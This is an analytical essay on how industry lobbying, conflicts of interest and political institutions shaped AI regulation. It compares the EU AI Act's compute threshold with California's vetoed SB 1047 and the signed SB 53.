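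In November, Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that Big Tech had largely succeeded in preventing the requirements that foundation models needed. Within weeks, negotiators agreed on binding duties for these models. The EU's platform laws are another reason for caution about claims of capture. Industry had most of the meetings on those laws too, but the EU still adopted strict rules for large platforms.

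The technology sector's annual lobbying budgets in Brussels rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023, mostly because the largest companies spent more. The German group LobbyControl has also reported record spending by the large US companies, according to heise online's *On Monopolies, Media Power, and Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty*. These budgets cover every EU law the companies lobbied on, so the amount spent on the AI Act or its compute threshold can't be determined from them.

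The US government also lobbied on the companies' behalf. In August 2023 it sent European policymakers a non-paper with suggested edits. One would have required the experts checking foundation models to be only "sufficiently" independent. A few weeks later, Microsoft asked negotiators to delete the references to independent experts.

### How the start-ups reached ministers

Aleph Alpha's twelve meetings between June and November 2023 included some with Chancellor Olaf Scholz, the economy minister Robert Habeck and the digital minister Volker Wissing. In August its founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the whole government as a guest at the cabinet's retreat in Meseberg. The company first appeared in the German parliament's lobby register on 17 August 2023, according to the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025). Some of the meetings may therefore have taken place before it registered,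 but this does not show a breach, because German law requires registration only above a certain level of lobbying.

The ministers also had something to gain from meeting Aleph Alpha. In April 2023 an internal memo at Habeck's ministry recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because the subject was getting so much media coverage. A start-up that could be presented as a German rival to OpenAI was useful to a minister who wanted to be seen supporting AI.

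Mistral had only 22 employees, but its representatives met Roberto Viola, head of the Commission's digital policy department, just over two months after the company was founded. In Paris, President Macron invited Mistral and another AI start-up, Dust, to dinner. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen "the highest instance of the state" make an announcement based on it the next. This is unusually direct testimony of influence, but it comes from Dust, not Mistral, and Corporate Europe Observatory does not identify the announcement.

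Bareis argues that access matters because it lets companies repeat a few persuasive stories to ministers, mainly that society cannot do without their technology and that Europe will fall behind its rivals. He thinks these stories helped produce the French, German and Italian position, although France's digital minister already sympathised with the start-ups in early June.

The result only partly served the start-ups, because the Act kept binding duties and a stricter tier. Andrulis still said "a lot of work led to significant improvements on the finish line", and Aleph Alpha probably gained from the lighter duties below the threshold.

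### Cédric O's move from minister to Mistral

Cédric O was close to Macron before either held office. He was a founding member of Macron's party, En Marche, according to a biography from the PRAIRIE Institute, a French AI research centre. He advised the president on the digital economy, became minister for digital affairs in March 2019, and left the government in May 2022. Less than a year later he co-founded Mistral.

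He held his shares through his consulting company, Nopeunteo, and advised Mistral on public affairs until February 2024, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the record of a parliamentary hearing. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that the shares had reportedly earned him €23 million, but did not say whether he had sold any or whether this was only their paper value.

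During the negotiations O also sat on a government advisory committee on generative AI, together with Mistral's chief executive and representatives of Google and Meta. He was advising the French state on AI while a company it might regulate was paying for his advice and could make him rich. This was a plain conflict of interest, whether or not he broke any rules, and French senators criticised it at the time.

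Corporate Europe Observatory says that France's ethics authority, the HATVP, had forbidden him to lobby his former colleagues or own shares in technology companies. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022) set narrower conditions. It barred him from investing in or working for a company only if, as a minister in the previous three years, he had supervised it, dealt with its contracts or helped decide its affairs. The same rule covered companies closely tied to such a firm. Mistral was founded eleven months after he left office, so he could not have had any of these dealings with Mistral itself as a minister.

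The conditions on lobbying were stricter. O could not approach the ministries responsible for the economy, finance and digital affairs until 20 May 2025. He also could not approach ministers who had served alongside him until three years after they stopped working together. If he had asked the economy minister, Bruno Le Maire, on Mistral's behalf in 2023 to oppose rules on AI models, he would have broken both conditions.

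But the opinion does not mention the president's office or the EU institutions, so he could still lobby two of the most useful targets. Corporate Europe Observatory says that he "has the ear of the French President" and played an outsized role in shaping the French position. It does not cite any instance of him approaching a minister or ministry that the conditions barred him from contacting.

Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024) reported that the HATVP confirmed in June 2024 that it had opened a file on O. The authority then issued two more opinions on his career moves, *Délibération n° 2024-187 du 9 juillet 2024* (2024) and *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024). There is no known public finding that he broke the conditions.

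The case came up again in February 2026, when the French parliament questioned Jean Maïa about his reappointment as the authority's president. A member of parliament described O's career without naming him and said that some of the authority's decisions had seemed too permissive. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 37* (2026), Maïa replied that the case raised the question of whether the authority could enforce its conditions, and that it had recently adopted a plan to check compliance more closely. Those checks matter because the authority allows about three-quarters of such moves with conditions and forbids fewer than one in ten.

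O answered under oath on 13 May 2026, telling a parliamentary inquiry that his positions had not changed "one iota" since he was a minister and that the rules he objected to had not existed then. His 2022 call for more regulation, which Corporate Europe Observatory cites against him, is consistent with this, because the draft Act at the time regulated uses of AI, and in 2026 he still praised that version. He also regretted the delay to the rules for high-risk uses, although those rules would burden his new company, which sells AI education products to parents.

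Other parts of his testimony were less accurate. He dated the disputed rules to September 2023, but the Parliament had adopted duties for foundation models in June, and he had helped start the executives' letter against them that same month. He also said that a developer whose training compute exceeds the threshold must apply for authorisation, but the Act requires only notification. He now thought the threshold was a problem only for small new companies, not for one with as much money as Mistral, although in October 2023 he had warned that the Act could kill Mistral.

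### The Microsoft partnership

On 26 February 2024, less than four weeks after the member states approved the Act's text, Mistral and Microsoft announced a partnership. Microsoft invested €15 million and was to provide the servers Mistral would use to train and sell its models. The investment was small, about 3% of what Mistral had raised by the end of 2023, but Mistral had spent months presenting itself to ministers as Europe's alternative to the American companies.

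Mistral and Microsoft were already in talks while Mistral lobbied to soften the Act, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that many people involved in the negotiations over the Act had noticed Microsoft, Google and other large companies lobbying less towards the end, because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft, and the Commission said it would look at the partnership under competition law.

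The overlap shows that Mistral had an interest it did not disclose to the people it was lobbying, but it does not show that Mistral acted on Microsoft's instructions. The companies' positions suggest that it did not. Microsoft had accepted duties for the most capable models by October 2023, while Mistral opposed regulating models at all. Mistral also had an obvious reason of its own to avoid regulation.

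Large companies would still have gained from a Mistral victory. Even without any agreement with Mistral, they could have lobbied less if they saw a more sympathetic company making the case. The Act ultimately put GPT-4, made by Microsoft's partner OpenAI, in the upper tier, so if Microsoft was using Mistral as a front, it gained little.

### What the SB 1047 campaign cost

No reliable total exists for what either side spent on SB 1047. California requires organisations that employ lobbyists, including companies, trade associations and the bill's sponsors, to file quarterly reports. These reports list the bills each organisation worked on and its total spending, but do not break that spending down by bill.

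The filings would also leave out much of the campaign, such as the website and podcast of Andreessen Horowitz, which managed $42 billion at the time, and statements by Fei-Fei Li and Nancy Pelosi, who were not lobbyists.

Political donations are another route to influence. The Nation reported that Representative Zoe Lofgren had taken hundreds of thousands of dollars from large technology companies and venture capital. Her district covers much of Silicon Valley, so she would probably receive money from the industry and hear its objections whatever her views on AI.

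Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported SB 1047, looks for an explanation of Governor Newsom's veto among his donors. It singles out the investor Ron Conway, who gave $200,000 to the campaign against Newsom's recall in 2021 and apparently lobbied against the bill. But the blog relies largely on anonymous sources from the supporters' side, and its author admits to not fully understanding why Conway opposed the bill. Newsom had also not said beforehand whether he would sign, so there is no stated position that Conway could be shown to have changed.

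### The sponsors and their funders

In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside organisations that propose it or help write and promote it. SB 1047's three sponsors therefore had closer access to its text than any company. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Center for AI Safety probably supplied much of the technical expertise. Economic Security California Action, a progressive group, contributed the plan for a public computing cluster. Encode Justice began as a group of teenagers who wanted young people to have a say on AI.

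The supporters began to influence Senator Wiener before there was a bill. He got the idea for it at gatherings in San Francisco where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed AI, according to the blog, which cites the New York Times. The blogger adds that his own former girlfriend once explained the risks to a state senator, who took them seriously. If a company had met a legislator this way and then helped to write his bill, its critics would have called that capture.

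Opponents focused on who funded the bill's sponsors. Goldman reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism (EA), funds the Center for AI Safety. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI a threat to human survival. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had funded other groups that supported the bill. Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, replied to a list of these organisations with "EA just doing EA things".

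A small circle of donors paid for much of the expertise behind the bill, and legislators can reasonably want to know that. The grants do not measure the donors' spending on lobbying, because the bill's sponsor was the Center's separate lobbying arm, the Action Fund. Nor are they evidence of a private interest, since a foundation that funds work on a danger it believes in does not make money when legislators act on that belief, even if it is wrong about the danger.

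### Dan Hendrycks's start-up

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, held equity in an AI-safety start-up while his organisation was promoting a bill that required developers to test their models and, later, to hire outside auditors. Critics said he could gain personally, because such a company might find many new customers if the bill passed.

Hendrycks responded by giving the equity away, which removed his financial stake in the start-up before the legislature's final vote. Astral Codex Ten puts the equity's value at about $20 million and dismisses the critics as "trolls" who wanted to discredit his lobbying. Some of them probably did, but the conflict of interest was real, and a legislator would have been right to ask about it. There is no evidence that hope of profit influenced the bill, and Hendrycks had worked on AI safety long before it.

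Hendrycks also advised Elon Musk's company xAI on safety. Musk endorsed SB 1047, which might soon have covered xAI, so it is hard to argue from this connection that Hendrycks was protecting the company from regulation. The connection could still have given xAI an early understanding of what the law would require.

### Whose interests did each side serve?

Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator described SB 1047 as a plan by the leading AI companies to keep out smaller competitors. The suspicion had some basis, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress in May 2023 to regulate AI, and established companies in other industries have often welcomed rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow. Some donors had also invested in AI companies. Tallinn, for example, had led an early investment in Anthropic.

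Most of the companies that the bill was supposed to benefit opposed it or asked for changes. Astral Codex Ten says this proved the accusation of capture "exactly wrong". That goes a little too far, because a company can oppose a law and still gain from it if its competitors suffer more. The bill's $100 million cost condition is better evidence against the accusation, because a rule keeps out small competitors only if it burdens them.

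The accusation of capture is more plausible when it concerns open models. If the bill had made Meta stop releasing its best models for anyone to download, companies selling access to closed models would have lost a free competitor. OpenAI and Google would have benefited most obviously, but neither supported the bill.

Supporters in turn accused investors of using start-ups as cover for large companies. Transformer pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator both owned stakes in OpenAI while claiming to speak for "the little guy". Andreessen Horowitz had also led Mistral's funding round in December 2023, so it had invested in a leading opponent of model rules on each side of the Atlantic. Hendrycks told Bloomberg that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content".

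The investors had interests they did not emphasise, and they exaggerated how many start-ups the bill would cover, but the start-ups were not just a pretext. Both firms own shares in many small companies that build on other people's models and would lose money if the best open models disappeared. The founders who signed Y Combinator's letter may have misread the bill, but they had reason to worry about their suppliers. As in the Mistral case, large and small companies could want the same outcome without one directing the other.

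Polls give some idea of what the public wanted, though few people probably followed the details. Astral Codex Ten reports that opponents published a poll with a heavily loaded question. When both sides agreed on the wording, Californians supported the bill by 62% to 25%. Transformer cites a different result, 77% support. Results depend a lot on how pollsters describe a technical bill.

### Political committees since 2025

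In summer 2025 the industry began to spend on elections as well as lobbying. *KI Lobbying im transatlantischen Vergleich*, a study from the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, describes the creation of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. Super PACs are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The founders included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the AI search company Perplexity and several technology investors. They announced more than $100 million at launch.

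Leading the Future took its strategy and some of its lobbyists from Fairshake, a committee funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake had paid for attack advertisements and supported the opponents of politicians who wanted to regulate cryptocurrency. Dozens of its preferred candidates won. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung sees this as a warning to other politicians that regulating the industry could end their careers.

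Anthropic funded the opposing side, announcing a $20 million donation in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic already had safety policies like those it wanted the law to require, so its critics could accuse it of paying for rules that would cost its competitors more. The same test should apply to this donation as to those of Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz.

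These are amounts the donors announced, not what the committees have spent. Super PACs have to report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission. A group like Public First Action can spend money on politics without being a super PAC itself, and it has weaker disclosure duties, so the public record of its money is likely to be less complete.

The effect of election spending is also harder to judge than that of lobbying. A legislator may drop a bill for fear of attack advertisements without ever having met the people who would pay for them, which leaves no meeting to count and perhaps no public change of position. The large committees formed too late to have influenced SB 1047's veto or the EU's threshold. Newsom still signed SB 53 about a month after Leading the Future launched.

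## Why the threshold survived in the EU but not in SB 1047

### The veto message

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His letter to the state Senate, *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), is largely about the threshold. He wrote that the central question in the debate was whether to base regulation on the cost and number of computations needed to develop a model, or on the system's actual risks.

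Newsom thought that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

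By these objections, the bill covered too few models if small ones can be dangerous, and too many if large ones are often harmless. A lower threshold would have addressed the objection about small models but strengthened the one about large models. A law that regulated uses could have addressed both. Mistral and the French, German and Italian governments had wanted that approach in Brussels.

But such a law would do little to prevent the catastrophes that SB 1047 was aimed at. One of the sources for Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill, read the veto message as a call to regulate applications. The blogger replied that a terrorist group adapting a model for an attack would be unlikely to comply with California's rules. He also doubted that anyone opposed the bill because it left out small models. His doubt was fair, since the main opponents often argued that size is a poor guide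 to risk but did not ask legislators to regulate small models.

Newsom accepted much of the case for the bill. He agreed with Senator Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face "severe consequences". He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, that states should leave such risks to the federal government. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

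Judging by his veto message alone, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 mainly because of the threshold. He did not mention the audits, the shutdown requirement, the attorney general's lawsuits or open-source models, although opponents had raised all of these issues.

### How Newsom reached his decision

Twelve days earlier, at a Salesforce conference in San Francisco, Newsom had given a different reason for hesitating. He worried that the bill would discourage AI development, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said. He was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and called some of the other AI bills on his desk "more surgical".

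The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that Newsom listened backstage at a conference while two leaders in the field argued for and against signing SB 1047. He said the outcome of a bill like this "depends on who the last person on the call was". If he was serious, the decision was close.

Many of the people trying to persuade Governor Newsom had money or influence. The Los Angeles Times found that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to his campaign against the 2021 recall. Meta and Google together spent nearly $800,000 in the first half of 2024 lobbying the state on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies. Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* says Andreessen Horowitz hired the lobbyist Jason Kinney, whom the piece describes as a Newsom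 confidant.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported in *Governor Newsom Vetoes Sweeping AI Regulation SB 1047* that observers considered this lobbying a key factor in the veto, along with opposition from California members of Congress. It may well have been, but Newsom did not always side with the industry. That year he also signed a law limiting "addictive feeds" for children, which Chamber of Progress opposed on behalf of members including Meta and Google.

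### Why the legislature did not override him

The legislature could have overridden Newsom's veto of SB 1047 with a two-thirds majority in each house, but the Assembly vote in August had fallen short of that. This was unusual among the bills he vetoed that year. CalMatters (2024), a California news site, counted 189 of them, of which 170 had passed with more than two-thirds in both houses.

Under the rules in the California State Assembly (2024) agenda, supporters would have had until the session ended on 30 November to find the six more Assembly votes needed to override the veto. Fifteen of the Assembly's 79 members had not voted on the bill in August, so an override was possible in theory. But the legislature had not overridden a governor since 1979. The most recent known attempt, in 2012, failed in the Senate by 13 votes to 22 (Vassar, 2012, *Blakeslee Attempts Veto Override*).

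Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at Berkeley, told CalMatters that governors tend to veto more bills after legislators override them, especially bills by members who voted for the override. Wiener, discussing another of his vetoed bills, said that overrides "just don't happen". Newsom's veto was therefore final in practice, although the state constitution allowed the legislature to override it.

The AI Act had entered into force two months before the veto. The table compares it with SB 1047 and with SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later:

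| | AI Act | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could stop it | The Parliament, or at least four governments with over 35% of the EU's population | The governor | The governor |
| What a refusal would have cost | The whole Act | One bill | One bill |
| Main duties above the threshold | Test models, reduce systemic risks and report incidents, unless the provider rebuts the presumption | Take reasonable care, undergo audits, and withhold models that pose an unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents |
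| Where the leading developers were | Mostly abroad | Mostly in California | Mostly in California |
| Who can change the compute figure | The Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | A state agency, with its board's approval | The legislature |

### One governor or many governments

Opponents of SB 1047 only had to persuade Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. Blocking the AI Act in the Council of the EU required at least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy together have about 47% of the population, but they still needed a fourth government to join them.

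That requirement was not hard to meet, and the Parliament could also have rejected the Act. Opponents therefore had at least as many ways to stop a law in the EU as in California. If the number of possible vetoes decided the outcome, the EU threshold should have been less likely to survive than California's.

The vetoes were less useful to opponents in Brussels because neither side could use one to get the law it wanted. The Parliament's negotiators refused any deal without binding duties on models, so if the three governments had blocked a deal that included them, there would have been no Act. The Parliament also needed the governments' votes, so both sides had a reason to bargain over what the duties would be.

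Newsom received a finished bill that he could only sign or reject. A governor can bargain before a bill reaches his desk, and Newsom sometimes did. When he vetoed a bill on driverless trucks the same weekend, he said he had offered several amendments that its supporters had not accepted. He mentioned no such offer in his message on SB 1047.

### What a refusal would have cost

The threshold was a small part of the AI Act. By December 2023 the EU institutions had been working on the Act for more than two and a half years, and European elections were due in June 2024. If the talks had failed, the institutions would have had little time to negotiate again before the elections, and a new Parliament might have wanted something different.

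The Act was also large enough for governments to trade provisions, perhaps including the rules on models and those on police use of facial recognition. A government that disliked the 10^25 figure could accept it in exchange for provisions it wanted. This fits the evidence from Brussels well, because France and Germany held out until February 2024 and then voted for an Act that still contained the threshold.

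Newsom gave up little by vetoing SB 1047. The bill would have protected whistleblowers and started work on a public computing cluster for researchers, but opponents pointed out in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* that the legislature had already reduced the cluster to a feasibility study. Newsom had also signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the 30 days before the veto. He cited them in his veto message, so he could reject SB 1047 and still say that California was regulating AI.

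### What the threshold triggered

In their letter, the opponents also claimed that some of SB 1047's requirements went further than the AI Act. That is true of the annual outside audits, the shutdown capability and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. European providers could also contest their classification and try to influence the code of practice that would explain their duties.

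Comparing the penalties is less favourable to the opponents. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover even if no one has been harmed. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is up to €300 million. Under SB 1047, the maximum civil penalty for a first violation involving a model whose training compute cost $500 million would have been $50 million, and it would have applied only after harm or an imminent threat.

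SB 1047 allowed courts to award damages with no fixed limit. A developer could have followed its own safety protocol and still faced a lawsuit over whether the protocol was good enough. This uncertainty was probably harder for companies to accept than the EU's large but capped fines, especially since those would not apply to model providers until August 2026.

Supporters tended to downplay the difference. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly required developers to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. That is a fair description of SB 53 but not of SB 1047.

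### Where the developers were

Newsom began the argument in his veto message by claiming that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. When the California Chamber of Commerce thanked him for the veto, it similarly said SB 1047 would have put the state's place as "the global hub of innovation" at risk (CalChamber, 2024).

European negotiators could defend the threshold more easily because it mainly affected foreign companies, as supporters of the top tier said at the time. The models thought to have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2023, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, were both American. Resistance within the EU partly fits this pattern. France and Germany, which had promising model developers of their own, fought the rules hardest, but Italy joined them without having a company that was prominent in the dispute.

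Location can't be the whole explanation, because California's legislators represented the same state as Newsom and most of them voted for the bill. Developers would also have gained little by leaving, since Wiener intended the bill to cover anyone doing business in California. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) said the bill would have set a de facto national standard in the absence of a federal law. That gave companies elsewhere a reason to oppose it too.

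### How officials could change the figure

Newsom wrote that "adaptability is critical," but SB 1047 was fairly adaptable, since a state agency could have raised or lowered its compute thresholds every year. The European Commission has a similar power but had not used it by late 2026.

The AI Act lets the Commission designate a small but dangerous model. SB 1047 had no such procedure, and this difference bears directly on Newsom's first objection.

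In a passage that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, Newsom's working group later praised the Act for letting regulators consider other measures and for allowing a scientific panel to alert them to models that the threshold missed. The group also advised California to make sure that it could replace the measure as well as update the number. This flexibility may be a good reason to prefer the EU's design, but there is little sign that it determined the outcome of either the Act or SB 1047.

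### What SB 53 adds

In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which came from the same senator as SB 1047, used the same 10^26 threshold, and applied to largely the same companies. Like SB 1047, it was a standalone bill, so he could have vetoed it without losing a larger law. These shared features can't by themselves explain why he vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53.

It is hard to accept that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 mainly because it regulated models by size and cost, since he later signed SB 53. That law also leaves out small models, and it takes no more account than SB 1047 did of how people use large ones. Its revenue test also places the main duties on the biggest companies, so his complaint about focusing on "the most expensive and large-scale models" applies even more to SB 53.

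Newsom may still have been consistent. He had complained about "stringent standards", and a crude threshold does less harm when the duties it triggers are light, much as Heim and Koessler had argued. On this reading, he could accept a 10^26 threshold for publishing safety policies but not for audits and lawsuits.

The procedure for changing the threshold also looks unimportant in California, because Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53, which is less flexible. If rigidity had been his main concern, he would have had more reason to veto SB 53.

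SB 53 limits how much institutions and location can explain, though it does not rule them out. Opponents had a good chance of stopping SB 1047 because the governor alone could veto it, but the same governor signed its successor. California adopted a compute threshold even though the companies are based there, but their presence may have affected how much the state was willing to demand above it. A threshold can also survive without a large law around it if it triggers only light duties, though the EU may have needed a large law to pass heavier ones.

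Lighter duties are the explanation that fits best, because the duties changed greatly between the two bills while the 10^26 figure stayed the same.

### Other changes between the two bills

The new revenue test gave start-ups clearer protection, but it probably mattered less than the lighter duties, because SB 1047's cost condition had already excluded nearly all small companies.

The working group gave Newsom expert advice on which to base a law, which he had said was missing in 2024. He could sign SB 53 as the result of a process he had started. But the group had advised against relying on compute alone, so its report helps explain why he signed a frontier AI law more than why that law kept the 10^26 threshold.

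A year had also passed without federal rules for frontier models, and the US Senate had rejected a ban on state rules. Newsom had written that a state law might be warranted if Congress did not act, so by his own reasoning the case for one was now stronger.

The companies had also changed their positions, and OpenAI, Google and Meta were no longer among the listed opponents. SB 53's lighter duties may have satisfied Newsom himself, or reduced the pressure on him by satisfying the companies, and his signing of the bill fits both explanations equally well. He did not wait for the whole industry to agree, since the trade associations still wanted changes when he signed it.

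### The limits of three cases

The AI Act and SB 1047 differed in nearly everything that might matter, including the threshold itself, so comparing them cannot isolate one cause. The two California bills make a better comparison because the state, the governor and the threshold were the same, but the duties, the revenue test, the expert advice, the companies' positions and the national politics all changed together. Chance may also have played a part in a close decision, as Newsom's remark about the last person on the call suggests.

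New York partly supports the explanation based on duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act after legislators agreed to make it milder, and the 10^26 threshold stayed. Her signing also shows that a single governor can use veto power to get changes instead of killing a bill. But New York is not an independent test, because its legislators were deliberately following California.

Records of any changes Newsom's office asked Wiener to make in August and September 2024 would be more useful than another comparison. They could show whether Newsom would have signed a lighter bill with the same threshold that year.
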